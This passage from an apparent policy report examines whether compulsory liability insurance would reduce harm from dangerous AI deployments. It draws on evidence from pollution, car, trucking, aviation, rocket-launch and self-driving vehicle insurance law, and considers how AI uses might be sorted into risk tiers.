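Elsewhere in China, insurance may have made firms more careless. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, followed firms as environmental liability insurance policies spread from place to place. Once the policies arrived, firms made less effort to treat their polluted water, though the decline was smaller where officials supervised them strictly. Differences in supervision may help explain why this result differs from the one in Shenzhen, but the two studies also used different measures, treatment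 effort here and violations in Shenzhen. If supervision does explain the difference, an insurance mandate will work best where the government already inspects firms, and may do harm where legislators hope it will replace inspections.

Compulsory car insurance is a far more familiar mandate, with a discouraging record. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the American states from 1970 to 1998, when most of them began to require it. The laws did cut the share of uninsured drivers, by 2.4 percentage points from a base of 12.9 per cent.

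Measuring the effect on deaths was harder, because accident rates may influence who buys insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used instrumental variables to isolate the changes in uninsured driving that the laws had caused. Each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 per cent. They concluded that people drove less carefully once an insurer would pay for accidents they caused.

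Together, those two figures imply that the laws raised deaths by about 5 per cent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they could not distinguish it from zero in their main estimates. The two calculations cover different years, because the figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. Cohen and Dehejia also suggest that people who stayed uninsured after it became illegal may have driven more carefully, which would hide some of the harm. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, links increases in the minimum amount of cover to higher death rates. These findings give no sign that compulsory car insurance made the roads safer, though they do not prove that it increased deaths.

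Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which accident victims claim from their own insurer and have a limited right to sue the other driver. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether these laws raise deaths. States had usually adopted them together with compulsory insurance, so Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects and found that limiting lawsuits increased deaths by about 6 per cent. Drivers seem to take more care when they can be sued, even though they already have their own lives to protect. This supports Weil and Arnold's warning against letting insurance replace liability.

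The contrast between cars and tanks is largely due to what an insurer can observe. An insurer can learn a tank's age from a form, and the tank won't work any differently once it is insured. A car insurer knows about past crashes and convictions but, in the years Cohen and Dehejia studied, could not tell whether a customer was speeding on a particular night.

### Rare disasters and everyday accidents

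Trout expects insurance to be most effective at reducing catastrophic harm to third parties, and sees little room for insurers to reduce small risks, such as accidents that harm customers. A firm that has small, frequent accidents soon learns what its carelessness costs. If Trout is right, a mandate confined to dangerous AI uses would require insurance where it can reduce harm the most.

Boomhower's figures partly fit this reading. Blowouts are rarer and more dangerous than most breaches of the water rules, and they fell by more. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the blowout figures are very imprecise statewide totals, while the violation figures come from individual firms' records.

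The petrol tanks fit less well, because their leaks were ordinary business losses. Before 1995 about one Michigan facility in fifteen had a leak each year, and the average clean-up cost $125,000. The best-documented success of insurance pricing therefore involves frequent, moderately expensive accidents. The frequency surely helped, since insurers had learned from thousands of leaks which tanks were risky. Car crashes are frequent too, but insurance seems either to have left the harm from them unchanged or to have increased it.

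These results are consistent with Trout's framework, which separates the potential of insurance from how much of that potential insurers realise. The potential depends on how badly firms behave without insurance. How much insurers realise depends partly on how predictable the risk is and how quickly it changes. For rare disasters, the potential is high but insurers realise little of it. This is a problem for the tiered proposal, because the uses with the strongest case for compulsory cover are also the ones for which insurers have the fewest past losses to learn from.

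Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether compulsory insurance reduces harm. If a hundred firms each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year, they would cause one disaster on average over ten years. If insurance halved the risk, the average would fall to half a disaster, and nobody could tell from the record whether insurance had worked. For harms this rare, the only evidence available is what insurers do to prevent them.

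The studies give some support to exempting low-risk uses from a mandate. A copywriting firm that can pay for its mistakes resembles the large Texas drillers, whose record hardly changed when the law required them to find a guarantor. The studies give much less support to the idea that compulsory insurance will prevent the worst accidents.

### How insurers try to prevent losses

Trout notes that besides setting prices and conditions, insurers sometimes coach their customers, pay for research into safer equipment and lobby governments for stricter rules. Michigan's tank insurers encouraged owners to use particular firms for leak detection and maintenance. But insurers do not always do such things. Insurance against hacking is the example that should most worry supporters of AI insurance, because it also covers software that changes constantly.

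Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff set out that record in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurers competed on price, made only shallow checks of their customers' security and reimbursed the ransoms that customers paid to hackers. An insurer that demands a thorough audit may lose the customer to a rival that asks only for a questionnaire. If it spends money finding out which defences work, its rivals can copy what it learns. Paying a ransom may cost the insurer less than covering weeks of lost business, but the money helps finance the next attack on somebody else, so insurance can add to the harm that outsiders suffer. Trout also collects examples from critics of insurers' record as private regulators, who complain that some insurers have encouraged box-ticking, and even the hiding of information, to protect customers from lawsuits.

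American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, is a pool of insurers that jointly cover US nuclear power plants against claims by the public. Its engineers inspect the plants, and its premiums depend partly on what they find. The pool has few customers and very large sums at stake, so it can afford to study each plant in detail, and an operator cannot easily escape an unwelcome inspection by switching to a less strict insurer. No one knows how many accidents the pool has prevented, because federal inspectors also monitor the plants and there is no group of uninsured reactors to compare them with.

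Trout's proposed mandate for the leading AI developers has a similar aim. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A mutual's policyholders own it and pay for one another's losses, so each has a reason to object when another is reckless. As the only insurer, it would also not need to compete for business by asking fewer questions. Trout would not let a company satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because that company would then supply both the money and the judgement. He thinks a broad mandate that accepts shallow cover would be worse than his proposal.

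The members of a mutual, however, might agree to go easy on one another or set terms that keep out a new competitor. The plan would also be hard to extend to the businesses that use AI in high-risk ways, which could include thousands of property managers, hospitals and chemical depots. Insurers would find it far harder to inspect them all than to inspect a small number of reactors, and the businesses could shop around for an undemanding policy, much as buyers of cyber insurance did.

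Michigan's experience is more encouraging, because ordinary commercial insurers competed for the tank owners' business and leaks still fell. This was possible because the most important facts were easy to check. Federal law had also spelled out what an owner must do after a leak, so insurers knew what they were promising to pay for. Where the important precautions are hard to observe, or the customer's liability is in doubt, competition is more likely to reward the insurer that checks its customers least. In those cases, a mandate for AI would need minimum standards of inspection as well as a minimum amount of cover.

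### From tanks and cars to AI

An insurer can check some precautions against AI accidents as easily as it can check the wall of a tank, such as whether a person reviews an agent's decisions, whether the agent needs a second approval to open a valve and whether the emergency shut-off works. If the system keeps a full log, the insurer can also see much more of its conduct than the car insurers in Cohen and Dehejia's study could see of a driver's. To that extent, AI may be easier to insure well than cars.

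Steel tanks, however, corrode slowly and in ways that engineers understand, whereas a developer can change the model behind an AI agent overnight. The safety tests that an insurer relied on may then mean little a few months later. AIUC's quarterly tests are a sensible response, but they don't replace a long record of losses. Zurich could charge ten times as much for an old tank because the industry had long experience of old tanks leaking. Insurers lack that experience with AI agents. Some losses may also go unrecorded. Leaked petrol stays in the soil until somebody tests it, but victims of a faulty AI decision may never learn that a machine was involved, in which case the loss will not appear in any insurer's records.

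Careless pricing may be more dangerous for AI insurance than the car studies suggest. A driver with full insurance still has a reason to be careful, because he can die in a crash. A company whose AI agent endangers only strangers lacks that reason, and once an insurer covers the damages, the company may have only its reputation and regulators to worry about. However, a company with a finance department probably watches its premium more closely than most drivers do.

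A mandate would probably also drive some AI businesses out of the market. Much of the improvement in Michigan and Texas came from bad operators leaving, so the crowding out of start-ups that Dattani fears from heavy rules is one of the ways a mandate works. Whether society gains depends on which firms leave, and if insurers cannot tell a careful start-up from a reckless one, they may price out both. The benefit may also be smaller than it was in the oilfields. Texas became safer partly because production moved to firms that drilled more carefully, but a large hospital and a small clinic may rent the same model and share its faults. Moving work from the clinic to the hospital would help with poor supervision and careless installation, but it would not fix errors in the model.

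## How do existing laws decide which dangerous activities must be insured?

Officials seldom know how careful a particular firm is, so most laws use something easier to check to decide which dangerous businesses must carry insurance and how much cover each one needs. American trucking law uses the cargo, and European aviation law uses the weight of the aircraft. Under American launch law, officials go further and simulate the accidents a rocket might have to work out what they would cost. Self-driving vehicles are the main use of AI that already has to be insured, and lawmakers have focused more on who pays the victim than on how dangerous each vehicle is.

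### Cargo, seats and weight

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the minimum insurance for American trucking companies. The stated purposes of its rules are to make sure that carriers can pay for the harm they do and to give them an extra incentive to operate safely. The minimum depends on what the truck carries.

| Cargo | Minimum cover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary goods, carried for hire | $750,000 |
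| Oil, hazardous waste and most other hazardous materials | $1 million |
| The most dangerous loads, such as explosives, highly poisonous gas or large tanks of hazardous chemicals | $5 million |

An official can estimate from the cargo roughly how bad a crash could be, but not how likely one is. A careful carrier and a reckless one hauling the same cargo need the same minimum cover, so only their premiums can reflect the difference between them. Even carriers of ordinary freight need cover, because a heavy truck can kill people whatever is in it.

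The legal boundaries are partly arbitrary. A haulier moving sofas between states for a customer needs $750,000 of cover, while a furniture maker delivering its own sofas in an identical truck has no federal minimum. Vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds are also exempt unless they carry the most dangerous loads. For buses and coaches working for hire between states, the minimum depends on the number of seats. The schedule reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm, requires $5 million for a vehicle with 16 or more seats and $1.5 million for a smaller one.

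A carrier can post a bond instead of buying insurance, or ask the FMCSA for permission to insure itself if it keeps a satisfactory safety rating. A rich carrier has the kind of alternative that Faure and Li wanted for AI. If a carrier buys insurance, the insurer must attach a standard federal form to the policy. The form requires the insurer to pay injured members of the public up to the required minimum, even if the policy's terms would have excused it, and the insurer then recovers the money from the carrier. A similar form for AI would cover cases like that of the property manager whose policy turned out to exclude the gas explosion.

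European law sets minimum insurance for aircraft by weight, much as the FMCSA sets it for trucks by cargo. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004), still in force, divides aircraft into ten bands by maximum take-off weight. It states the minimums in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund values from a basket of currencies. An aircraft under 500 kilograms needs 0.75 million SDRs of cover for harm to third parties, and one of 500 tonnes or more needs 700 million. Cover for passengers is separate and must be at least 250,000 SDRs per passenger, according to the Irish Aviation Authority's *Insurance Requirements for Air Carriers and Aircraft Operators*.

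An aircraft's weight is a fair guide to the damage it would do if it crashed into houses, and an official can read it off the certificate of airworthiness. But setting insurance requirements by weight band makes them jump at each threshold. An aircraft just under 12 tonnes must be insured for at least 18 million SDRs, and one at 12 tonnes for at least 80 million, although the heavier aircraft is hardly more dangerous.

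The regulation exempts kites, parachutes and model aircraft under 20 kilograms. It does not define "model aircraft", an omission that has become much more important since 2004 because businesses now fly drones. Coverdrone, which sells drone insurance and so has an interest in the answer, argues that drones only appear to be exempt. If a drone flown for work is not a model aircraft, a surveyor's two-kilogram drone needs insurance even though a hobbyist's fifteen-kilogram model does not.

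### Calculating the loss from a rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, sets a separate "maximum probable loss" for each licensed activity. This is the largest loss from injury and property damage that one could reasonably expect. A rocket's cargo or weight would be a poor guide to the danger, because the same rocket is much less dangerous over an empty ocean than over a town.

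The launch company first sends the FAA a description of the flight, and the FAA, not the company, calculates the maximum probable loss. *§ 440.7 Determination of maximum probable loss*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the FAA 90 days to do this and lets it change the figure later if new information arrives.

A report to Congress by the FAA (2021) explains the calculation. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, with the rocket failing at different moments and in different ways. For each accident the program works out where the debris falls and how many people it kills or seriously injures, and it attaches a probability. Adding the results together gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. Suppose a launch produces these invented figures:

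| Casualties | Chance of at least this many | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | $3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | $300 million |

The FAA next needs a probability cut-off, because almost any disaster is possible with enough bad luck. Under eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions*, it counts losses to third parties that have at least a one in ten million chance of happening. In the table, that cut-off corresponds to 30 casualties. At $3 million each, they come to $90 million, and the FAA adds an estimate for property damage. The cut-off for the government's own property and staff is one in 100,000, because the government accepts more risk in supporting a launch than a bystander does.

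eCFR's *§ 440.9 Insurance requirements for licensed or permitted activities* also caps the required insurance at $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property, or at the most the world market will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. Launch law therefore doesn't give insurers the veto that Faure and Li feared, because the required amount falls when they will not sell enough cover. The company may also put money in escrow or prove in some other way that it can pay.

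If our rocket did $400 million of harm, the insurer would pay the first $90 million (leaving property aside). The federal government would pay the other $310 million, but only if Congress approved the money. eCFR's *§ 440.19 United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* limits the government's share to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, which the FAA put at about $3 billion in 2016. It also rules out payment for anyone guilty of wilful misconduct. Once the insurance and the government's share run out, whoever is legally liable has to pay. The arrangement is temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. SpaceNews reported that the defence bill of December 2024 extended it through September 2028.

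The government can also pay for losses below the required insurance amount when policies carry a usual exclusion, one for a risk that nobody will insure at a reasonable price. The standard example is nuclear material on a spacecraft. An AI law with a similar clause would move the cost of excluded AI harms from victims to taxpayers.

One policy has to protect everyone involved in the launch, including contractors, customers and the government. These parties also agree not to sue each other over their own losses. So after an accident, the bystander doesn't have to wait for compensation while the rocket company and the maker of a faulty valve argue over who was at fault. The property manager and the builder of its AI agent might well delay compensation with such an argument.

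### How much of the calculation is science?

The simulation depends heavily on two numbers that people chose. The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an advisory group drawn largely from the aerospace industry, traces the one-in-ten-million cut-off to a 1996 proposal. Officials had considered one in a million but rejected it because they thought launches from federal sites were so safe that the maximum probable loss would come out at zero. They did not believe Congress had meant nobody to buy insurance, so they picked a cut-off that gave a loss above zero.

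The committee wants to move the cut-off to one in a million. In the invented example, this would cut the requirement from $90 million to $30 million. The committee's members have a financial interest in the change because they would pay lower premiums, but they are right that the current cut-off did not come from actuarial evidence.

Their other argument is weaker. They point out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That record is good evidence that the chance of an injury is below about three in a thousand per launch, but it is too short to show whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

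The other choice is what dollar value to assign to a casualty. The FAA has used $3 million since the 1980s, and a study it commissioned suggested roughly doubling that. The committee wanted to keep the $3 million figure. According to the FAA staff who briefed the committee, casualties rather than property determine about 80 per cent of the third-party requirements for the flight itself, so doubling the value would nearly double many of them. The committee put the usual requirement at around $100 million, and thought $300 million or $400 million of coverage would probably be unobtainable if every launch company needed that much.

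A regulator would struggle to calculate a maximum probable loss for AI, because the method depends on knowing how likely an accident is. The chemical firm in the earlier example would have to insure the full $100 million, since its 1 per cent yearly risk is far above the FAA's cut-off, but the example simply assumed that risk. Engineers can model how a gas cloud would drift over a town, much as the FAA models debris. They have no comparable way to establish whether an AI agent will open the wrong valves once in a thousand years or once in ten million. A regulator could reasonably drop the probability and ask only how bad a credible accident would be, which would make the method similar to the trucking schedule.

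A cut-off for each flight also does not account for the number of flights. If 10,000 launches each had a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding their cover, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in a thousand. For a million AI deployments at the same odds, it would be nearly one in ten if their failures were independent. But deployments that share a model may well fail together.

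### Self-driving vehicles

Since 2012, California's Vehicle Code has required manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance before they test self-driving vehicles on public roads, and again before they deploy them. A company that fits its driving system to someone else's car can also count as a manufacturer. The required sum is the same however many cars the company has.

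California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it would also allow heavy driverless vehicles. These must still comply with the state and federal rules for commercial vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) notes that robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

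California's rule ensures that some money is available for compensation, but the injured person must still establish a right to it. A cyclist hit by a driverless car normally has to show that the manufacturer or operator was careless or that the car was defective. If she succeeds, or the company settles, its insurer pays up to the limit. She can pursue the company, and perhaps the supplier of a faulty part, for the rest.

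Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable to the injured person when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to find the error in the software or prove that anyone was careless, although their compensation falls if they were partly to blame. The person in the driver's seat can also claim, unless the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

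After paying, the insurer can recover its money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, often the manufacturer. This leaves the hard dispute about defective software to two companies that can afford experts. The Act also gives owners a reason to install safety-critical software updates. If an owner knowingly skips one and the car then hits a cyclist, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can reclaim the money from the owner. The insurer can also refuse a claim for the owner's own injuries if the policy says so.

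Germany reaches a similar result through older law. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the car causes, whether a person or a computer was driving. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim from the insurer directly. The insurer takes over any claim its customer had against the manufacturer. When Germany legalised automated driving in 2017, it raised the cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million if the driving system caused the accident. A victim who can prove fault may claim more.

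A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off remotely. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor's liability. Cars that switch between human and computer control must record when each switch happens, which helps show whether the person or the computer was driving at the time of a crash.

| | Who pays the victim first | What the victim must show | Whom the payer can pursue |
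|---|---|---|---|
| California | The liable company or its insurer | Usually carelessness or a defect | Others who share the blame, such as a parts supplier |
| Britain | The vehicle's insurer | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | Anyone else liable, often the manufacturer |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury | The manufacturer, if the vehicle was defective |

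Weil and Arnold object that insurance is useless where nobody is liable. The British and German rules come closer to answering this objection because in both countries the same body of law settles both liability and insurance. In the apartment block example, the British rule would let the neighbour claim from the property company's insurer without proving that the company was careless to trust an untested agent. The insurer would then argue with the agent's builder over who should pay.

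That rule would be harder to extend to other uses of AI than the car cases suggest. The neighbour might never learn that software had misfiled a call, whereas a cyclist knows that a car hit her. Britain and Germany also added self-driving cars to a system in which nearly every car already had an insurer, and most uses of AI have no such system. Lawmakers were not relying on insurance to make the cars safe, and ordinary car insurance mandates have a poor record of preventing deaths.

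### Insurance duties for other uses of AI

Outside road vehicles, very few laws in force in 2026 require insurance for a system specifically because it uses AI. Russia probably comes closest to a general mandate. It lets companies test new technology under "experimental legal regimes", which suspend some ordinary rules for a limited time. A law of July 2024 requires participants to insure their liability for harm to people's lives, health or property, including harm from AI. The minimum insured sum depends on the terms of each experiment.

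The duty applies to companies that take part in an experiment, whether or not their work is especially dangerous. A company that can lawfully use the same AI system without an exemption has no such duty. This makes some sense, because the state has removed one protection and requires another in exchange. But the duty is a condition of a special permission, and it does not sort AI uses by danger in the way Dattani imagined.

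The best-known AI statutes do not require companies to insure high-risk uses. The EU's AI Act lists many such uses and places many duties on the companies behind them, but insurance is not one of those duties. The Act does normally require liability insurance from notified bodies, the outside organisations that check whether some high-risk systems meet the rules. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have extended compulsory insurance to the companies that run high-risk systems, but it never became law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, do not require insurance either.

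Some older mandates cover AI without mentioning it. European law requires the same cover for an aircraft whether a pilot or a program flies it, and US law requires $5 million of cover for a tanker of poisonous gas regardless of who or what drives it. Requiring insurance for an activity, whatever controls it, may be the easiest way to build a mandate for dangerous uses. If the chemical depot had to insure against toxic releases from any cause, nobody would have to decide whether its control software counted as AI. The approach fails where AI creates a danger that no existing mandate addresses, as with the misfiled gas call.

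### Paperwork, evasion and old numbers

The trucking and aviation schedules cost very little to run. A trucking company keeps a form at its main office and shows it to members of the public who ask. An Irish airline fills in a declaration every year, and the Irish Aviation Authority can suspend or revoke its licence if its cover lapses. However, the European Commission's review of the aviation rules, *Insurance requirements for aircraft operators in the EU* (2008), found that brokers often issued the insurance certificates because several insurers shared the risk on one aircraft, and that some governments had questioned whether a broker's certificate was sufficient.

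The launch method takes far more work. In a notice on the paperwork, the FAA expected about ten applicants to spend roughly 100 hours each on the information alone. The industry committee understood that only a few people at the agency could run the analysis, and complained that the FAA had refused it full access to the reports behind the method.

Individual calculation was tolerable while launches were rare. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries by 2035. A company may reuse information from an earlier application if nothing relevant has changed. This helps when the same rocket flies the same route every week, but it would help less with AI agents whose developers keep changing the model. Individual calculation might still suit a few hundred chemical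 plants or power stations, but it could not suit every business with an AI receptionist.

Simple measures are easier to get round. European rules on drone registration and training have long set a threshold at 250 grams, and manufacturers designed popular models to weigh just less. In June 2026 DroneXL (2026) reported a proposal to lower it to 100 grams. This threshold doesn't concern insurance, but a weight limit for insurance invites the same response, and so does the 10,001-pound threshold for trucks. Avoiding a weight limit can still reduce risk, since a lighter drone does less damage if it hits someone. An AI company, however, might find it cheaper to change the description than the product, for example by claiming that an agent that controls valves only advises the operator.

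The launch rule is much harder to evade. Under eCFR's *§ 440.5 General*, nobody may begin a licensed launch before showing that they meet the insurance requirements, and nobody can launch a rocket in secret. A company can reduce the amount of insurance it needs by choosing a more remote site or a safer route, but those choices are desirable because they make the launch less dangerous.

The dollar amounts in all of these laws are hard to keep up to date. The FMCSA's schedule is still headed "January 1, 1985". Consumer prices doubled between 1989 and 2016 on the FAA's figures, so the $750,000 trucking minimum would have had to exceed $1.5 million by 2016 to keep its value. The FMCSA began to consider an increase in 2014 but gave up in 2017, saying it lacked the data to justify one. The launch committee cites an average settlement of $5.2 million for a death in a small aircraft or helicopter.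 If a road death led to the same settlement, the trucking minimum would cover about a seventh of it.

The minimum third-party cover that Europe requires for aircraft has not changed since 2004. California's $5 million minimum for self-driving cars dates from 2012, and the cost of one accident has probably exceeded it already. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million. A start-up with no rich parent company and little money beyond the minimum cover could not have paid that much.

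For launches, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to review the $500 million and $100 million insurance ceilings every year, but they haven't changed since Congress set them in 1988. Congress linked only the limit on what the government pays to inflation, so as prices rise, the taxpayers' share of a very large accident grows while the industry's ceiling stays the same.

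## How could AI deployments be sorted into tiers?

The legislative design closest to Dattani's division is the draft law that Faure and Li criticised, which would have required insurance only for AI systems on a list of dangerous ones. The European Parliament annexed the draft to its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), in which it asked the European Commission to propose new legislation. Parliament adopted the resolution that October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

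### The European Parliament's two tiers

Under the draft, a system is high-risk if it operates autonomously and has a significant potential to harm people in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential is significant depends on how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomously the system makes decisions, and how and where the operator uses it.

"Random" here means that nobody could name most of the people at risk when the system starts work. The European Parliament's examples were people in a public square and people in a neighbouring house, and the second almost exactly matches the woman next door to the apartment block. Parliament contrasted them with a patient having surgery or a customer watching a demonstration in a small shop, who is known in advance and has usually agreed to the use of the system.

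The operator of a listed system would have been strictly liable, with no defence except force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. The operator of an unlisted system could have escaped liability by proving that it chose a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. Putting this burden of proof on the operator would have helped the neighbour even if the gas-call agent had not been listed.

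The draft also capped compensation under the strict liability rule. The maximum was €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that caused a provable economic loss. All the victims of one accident would have shared these sums. If a toxic cloud injured 100 people, they would have received at most €20,000 each on average. The reason given for the low ceiling in the draft's introduction is that it concerns harm to a single person, which is hard to reconcile with making many victims share the money.

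Caps on liability make a risk easier to insure, because the insurer knows the most it could owe, but they leave victims to bear any loss above the cap. Faure and Li point out that lawmakers can instead limit the insurance that a firm must carry and leave its liability unlimited.

The annex that should have listed the high-risk systems was blank, so a huge majority of the Parliament could agree on having two tiers without agreeing on what belonged in the upper one. Faure and Li thought the Parliament was mandating insurance with hardly any information about the losses. They contrasted this with European environmental law, where firms have no general duty to show that they can pay for accidents, even though accidents have bankrupted operators and left victims unpaid. They preferred the test of an expert group that had advised the Commission in 2019, which considered compulsory insurance more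 suitable the less likely an operator was to be able to compensate its victims.

The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, and the Commission never proposed the regulation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove without requiring insurance, but it dropped that proposal in 2025.

### Why the AI Act's high-risk list is a poor guide

The EU adopted risk tiers in the AI Act of 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems. It requires systems such as chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most others alone.

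Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It is also high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A provider (a firm that develops a system and puts it on the market) can exempt a system with a listed use if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must register the system and record its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

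These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). An insurance mandate that adopted the Act's high-risk category now would rely on a category that no authority has yet enforced.

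A deeper problem is that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A police force that misuses facial recognition can do serious wrong, but the state behind it can pay any damages, so there is no judgment-proof problem for insurance to solve. A biased hiring tool can humiliate people whose losses a court would value at very little, so an insurance premium would reflect only a small part of that wrong. Where courts do award damages for such harm, Faure and Li expect insurers to struggle to predict claims, such as a claim that an advertising algorithm discriminates.

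The Act's list also leaves out some uses that could bankrupt their operators. Its entry for critical infrastructure covers road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not cover chemical depots, so agents that control a depot's valves would be high-risk only if they counted as part of a product that needs an outside assessment. The list does not mention agents that make payments either.

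A legislature that wants to identify who might leave victims uncompensated needs a different list from the Act's. The Act's list can still work for a safety law, since it makes sense to test a hiring tool for bias whether or not the employer is rich.

### Six criteria applied to six deployments

The economic argument for a mandate supplies three of the criteria for listing high-risk uses. They are the worst plausible loss, meaning the most harm a credible accident could do, how much of that loss would fall on third parties, and how much the operator could pay. The worst plausible loss resembles the maximum probable loss for a rocket launch, except that nobody can yet reliably estimate its probability.

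Three more factors concern the technology. Autonomy is how much a system can do before a person has a chance to stop it. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. Shared causes are faults, usually in a common model, that could produce losses in many places at once.

The table applies five of these criteria to six deployments, using invented loss figures. It omits the operator's ability to pay, which depends on the firm, not the use.

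| Deployment | Worst plausible loss | Who is harmed | Acts without approval? | Can it be undone? | Could one fault cause many losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | $200,000 libel claim | A competitor | No | Mostly | Seldom |
| Airline's customer-service agent | $500 per customer | Customers | Yes | Yes, with a refund | Yes |
| Hiring tool | $2 million in claims against one employer | Job applicants | Often | Partly | Yes |
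| Medical triage tool | $10 million for one badly injured patient | Patients | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Agent that pays bills for an accountant's clients | $5 million, its spending limit | Mostly clients | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Control software for a power grid | Billions of dollars, and deaths | A whole region | Yes | Only the power cut | Yes |

Most of the criteria put AI that writes marketing copy in the low-risk tier and AI used in the power grid in the high-risk tier. But compulsory insurance for grid uses might achieve less than the size of the harm suggests, because American utilities often owe customers little or nothing for an ordinary power cut. Regulators have approved terms that limit the utilities' liability.

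On the insurance criteria, the hiring tool belongs in the lower tier, as Faure and Li argued, because a large employer could easily pay $2 million. But if 2,000 employers use the same biased software, the claims could reach $4 billion, and the firm that sells it might have to pay some of them, which could ruin it.

The criteria conflict most over medical triage. The injury may be permanent, and the AI Act lists triage systems for emergency patients as high-risk. But the European Parliament's definition might well exclude the tool, because patients are identifiable people who came for treatment. Patients are also the clinic's customers, and the case for a mandate is usually weaker when customers bear the risk. However, a patient with chest pain can't judge the software or shop around. The operator's wealth also matters, because a hospital group with $500 million in assets could pay a $10 million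 claim, while a clinic with $1 million could pay only a tenth of it. Many hospitals and clinics already carry malpractice insurance, and for them the law might only need to stop insurers from excluding AI from that coverage.

The payment agent looks dangerous if tiers depend on autonomy and reversibility, because it acts alone and a bank transfer can be hard to recall. It looks much safer if they depend on harm to strangers, since most of the money belongs to the accountant's own clients. If the agent spent only its owner's money, the owner would bear most of the loss, and a mandate to protect outsiders would have little purpose. The accountant also controls how much harm the agent can do by setting its spending limit. Cutting the limit from $5 million to $50,000 could move the agent into a lower tier, which would be a good result because the possible loss would have shrunk.

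A label such as "customer service" is a poor guide to a deployment's risk. The airline's agent and the apartment block's agent, which misfiled the gas call, both answered customers, perhaps with the same underlying model. The apartment block's deployment was more dangerous because tenants relied on the agent in an emergency.

A regulator could sort deployments by whether a credible accident could cost third parties more than the operator can pay. This test comes from the judgment-proof argument, and the size of any shortfall would suggest how much cover to require. Autonomy and reversibility would help to estimate the loss and set the premium, while shared causes would matter most to the seller of the model and to insurers with many customers using it. The test is better than adding up scores on all six criteria, which would let a high score for autonomy make up for the absence of any serious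 harm. Adding scores would also count some dangers twice, because autonomy and irreversibility matter largely by making accidents more likely or more costly.

Officials cannot easily value every operator's assets, so a law would probably have to list dangerous activities and let firms opt out of insurance if they prove they can pay claims themselves, much as American trucking law does.

### Gaming the boundary

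Firms will have good reason to stay in the lower tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites a study for the European Commission which estimated that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the AI Act for one high-risk product. An insurance mandate that used the Act's high-risk category would add a premium to that cost.

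The easiest way for a seller to avoid paying for insurance is to describe its product differently. According to the European Parliament and Council, whether software has a safety function depends on the purpose that its provider gives it. Software meant only for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function, so a seller might call its grid controller an "optimiser". But the new definition on EUR-Lex also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, which should include the optimiser if a fault could start a fire. An insurance law would do better to use only that second part of the definition, because the harm a failure causes doesn't depend on how the seller describes the software.

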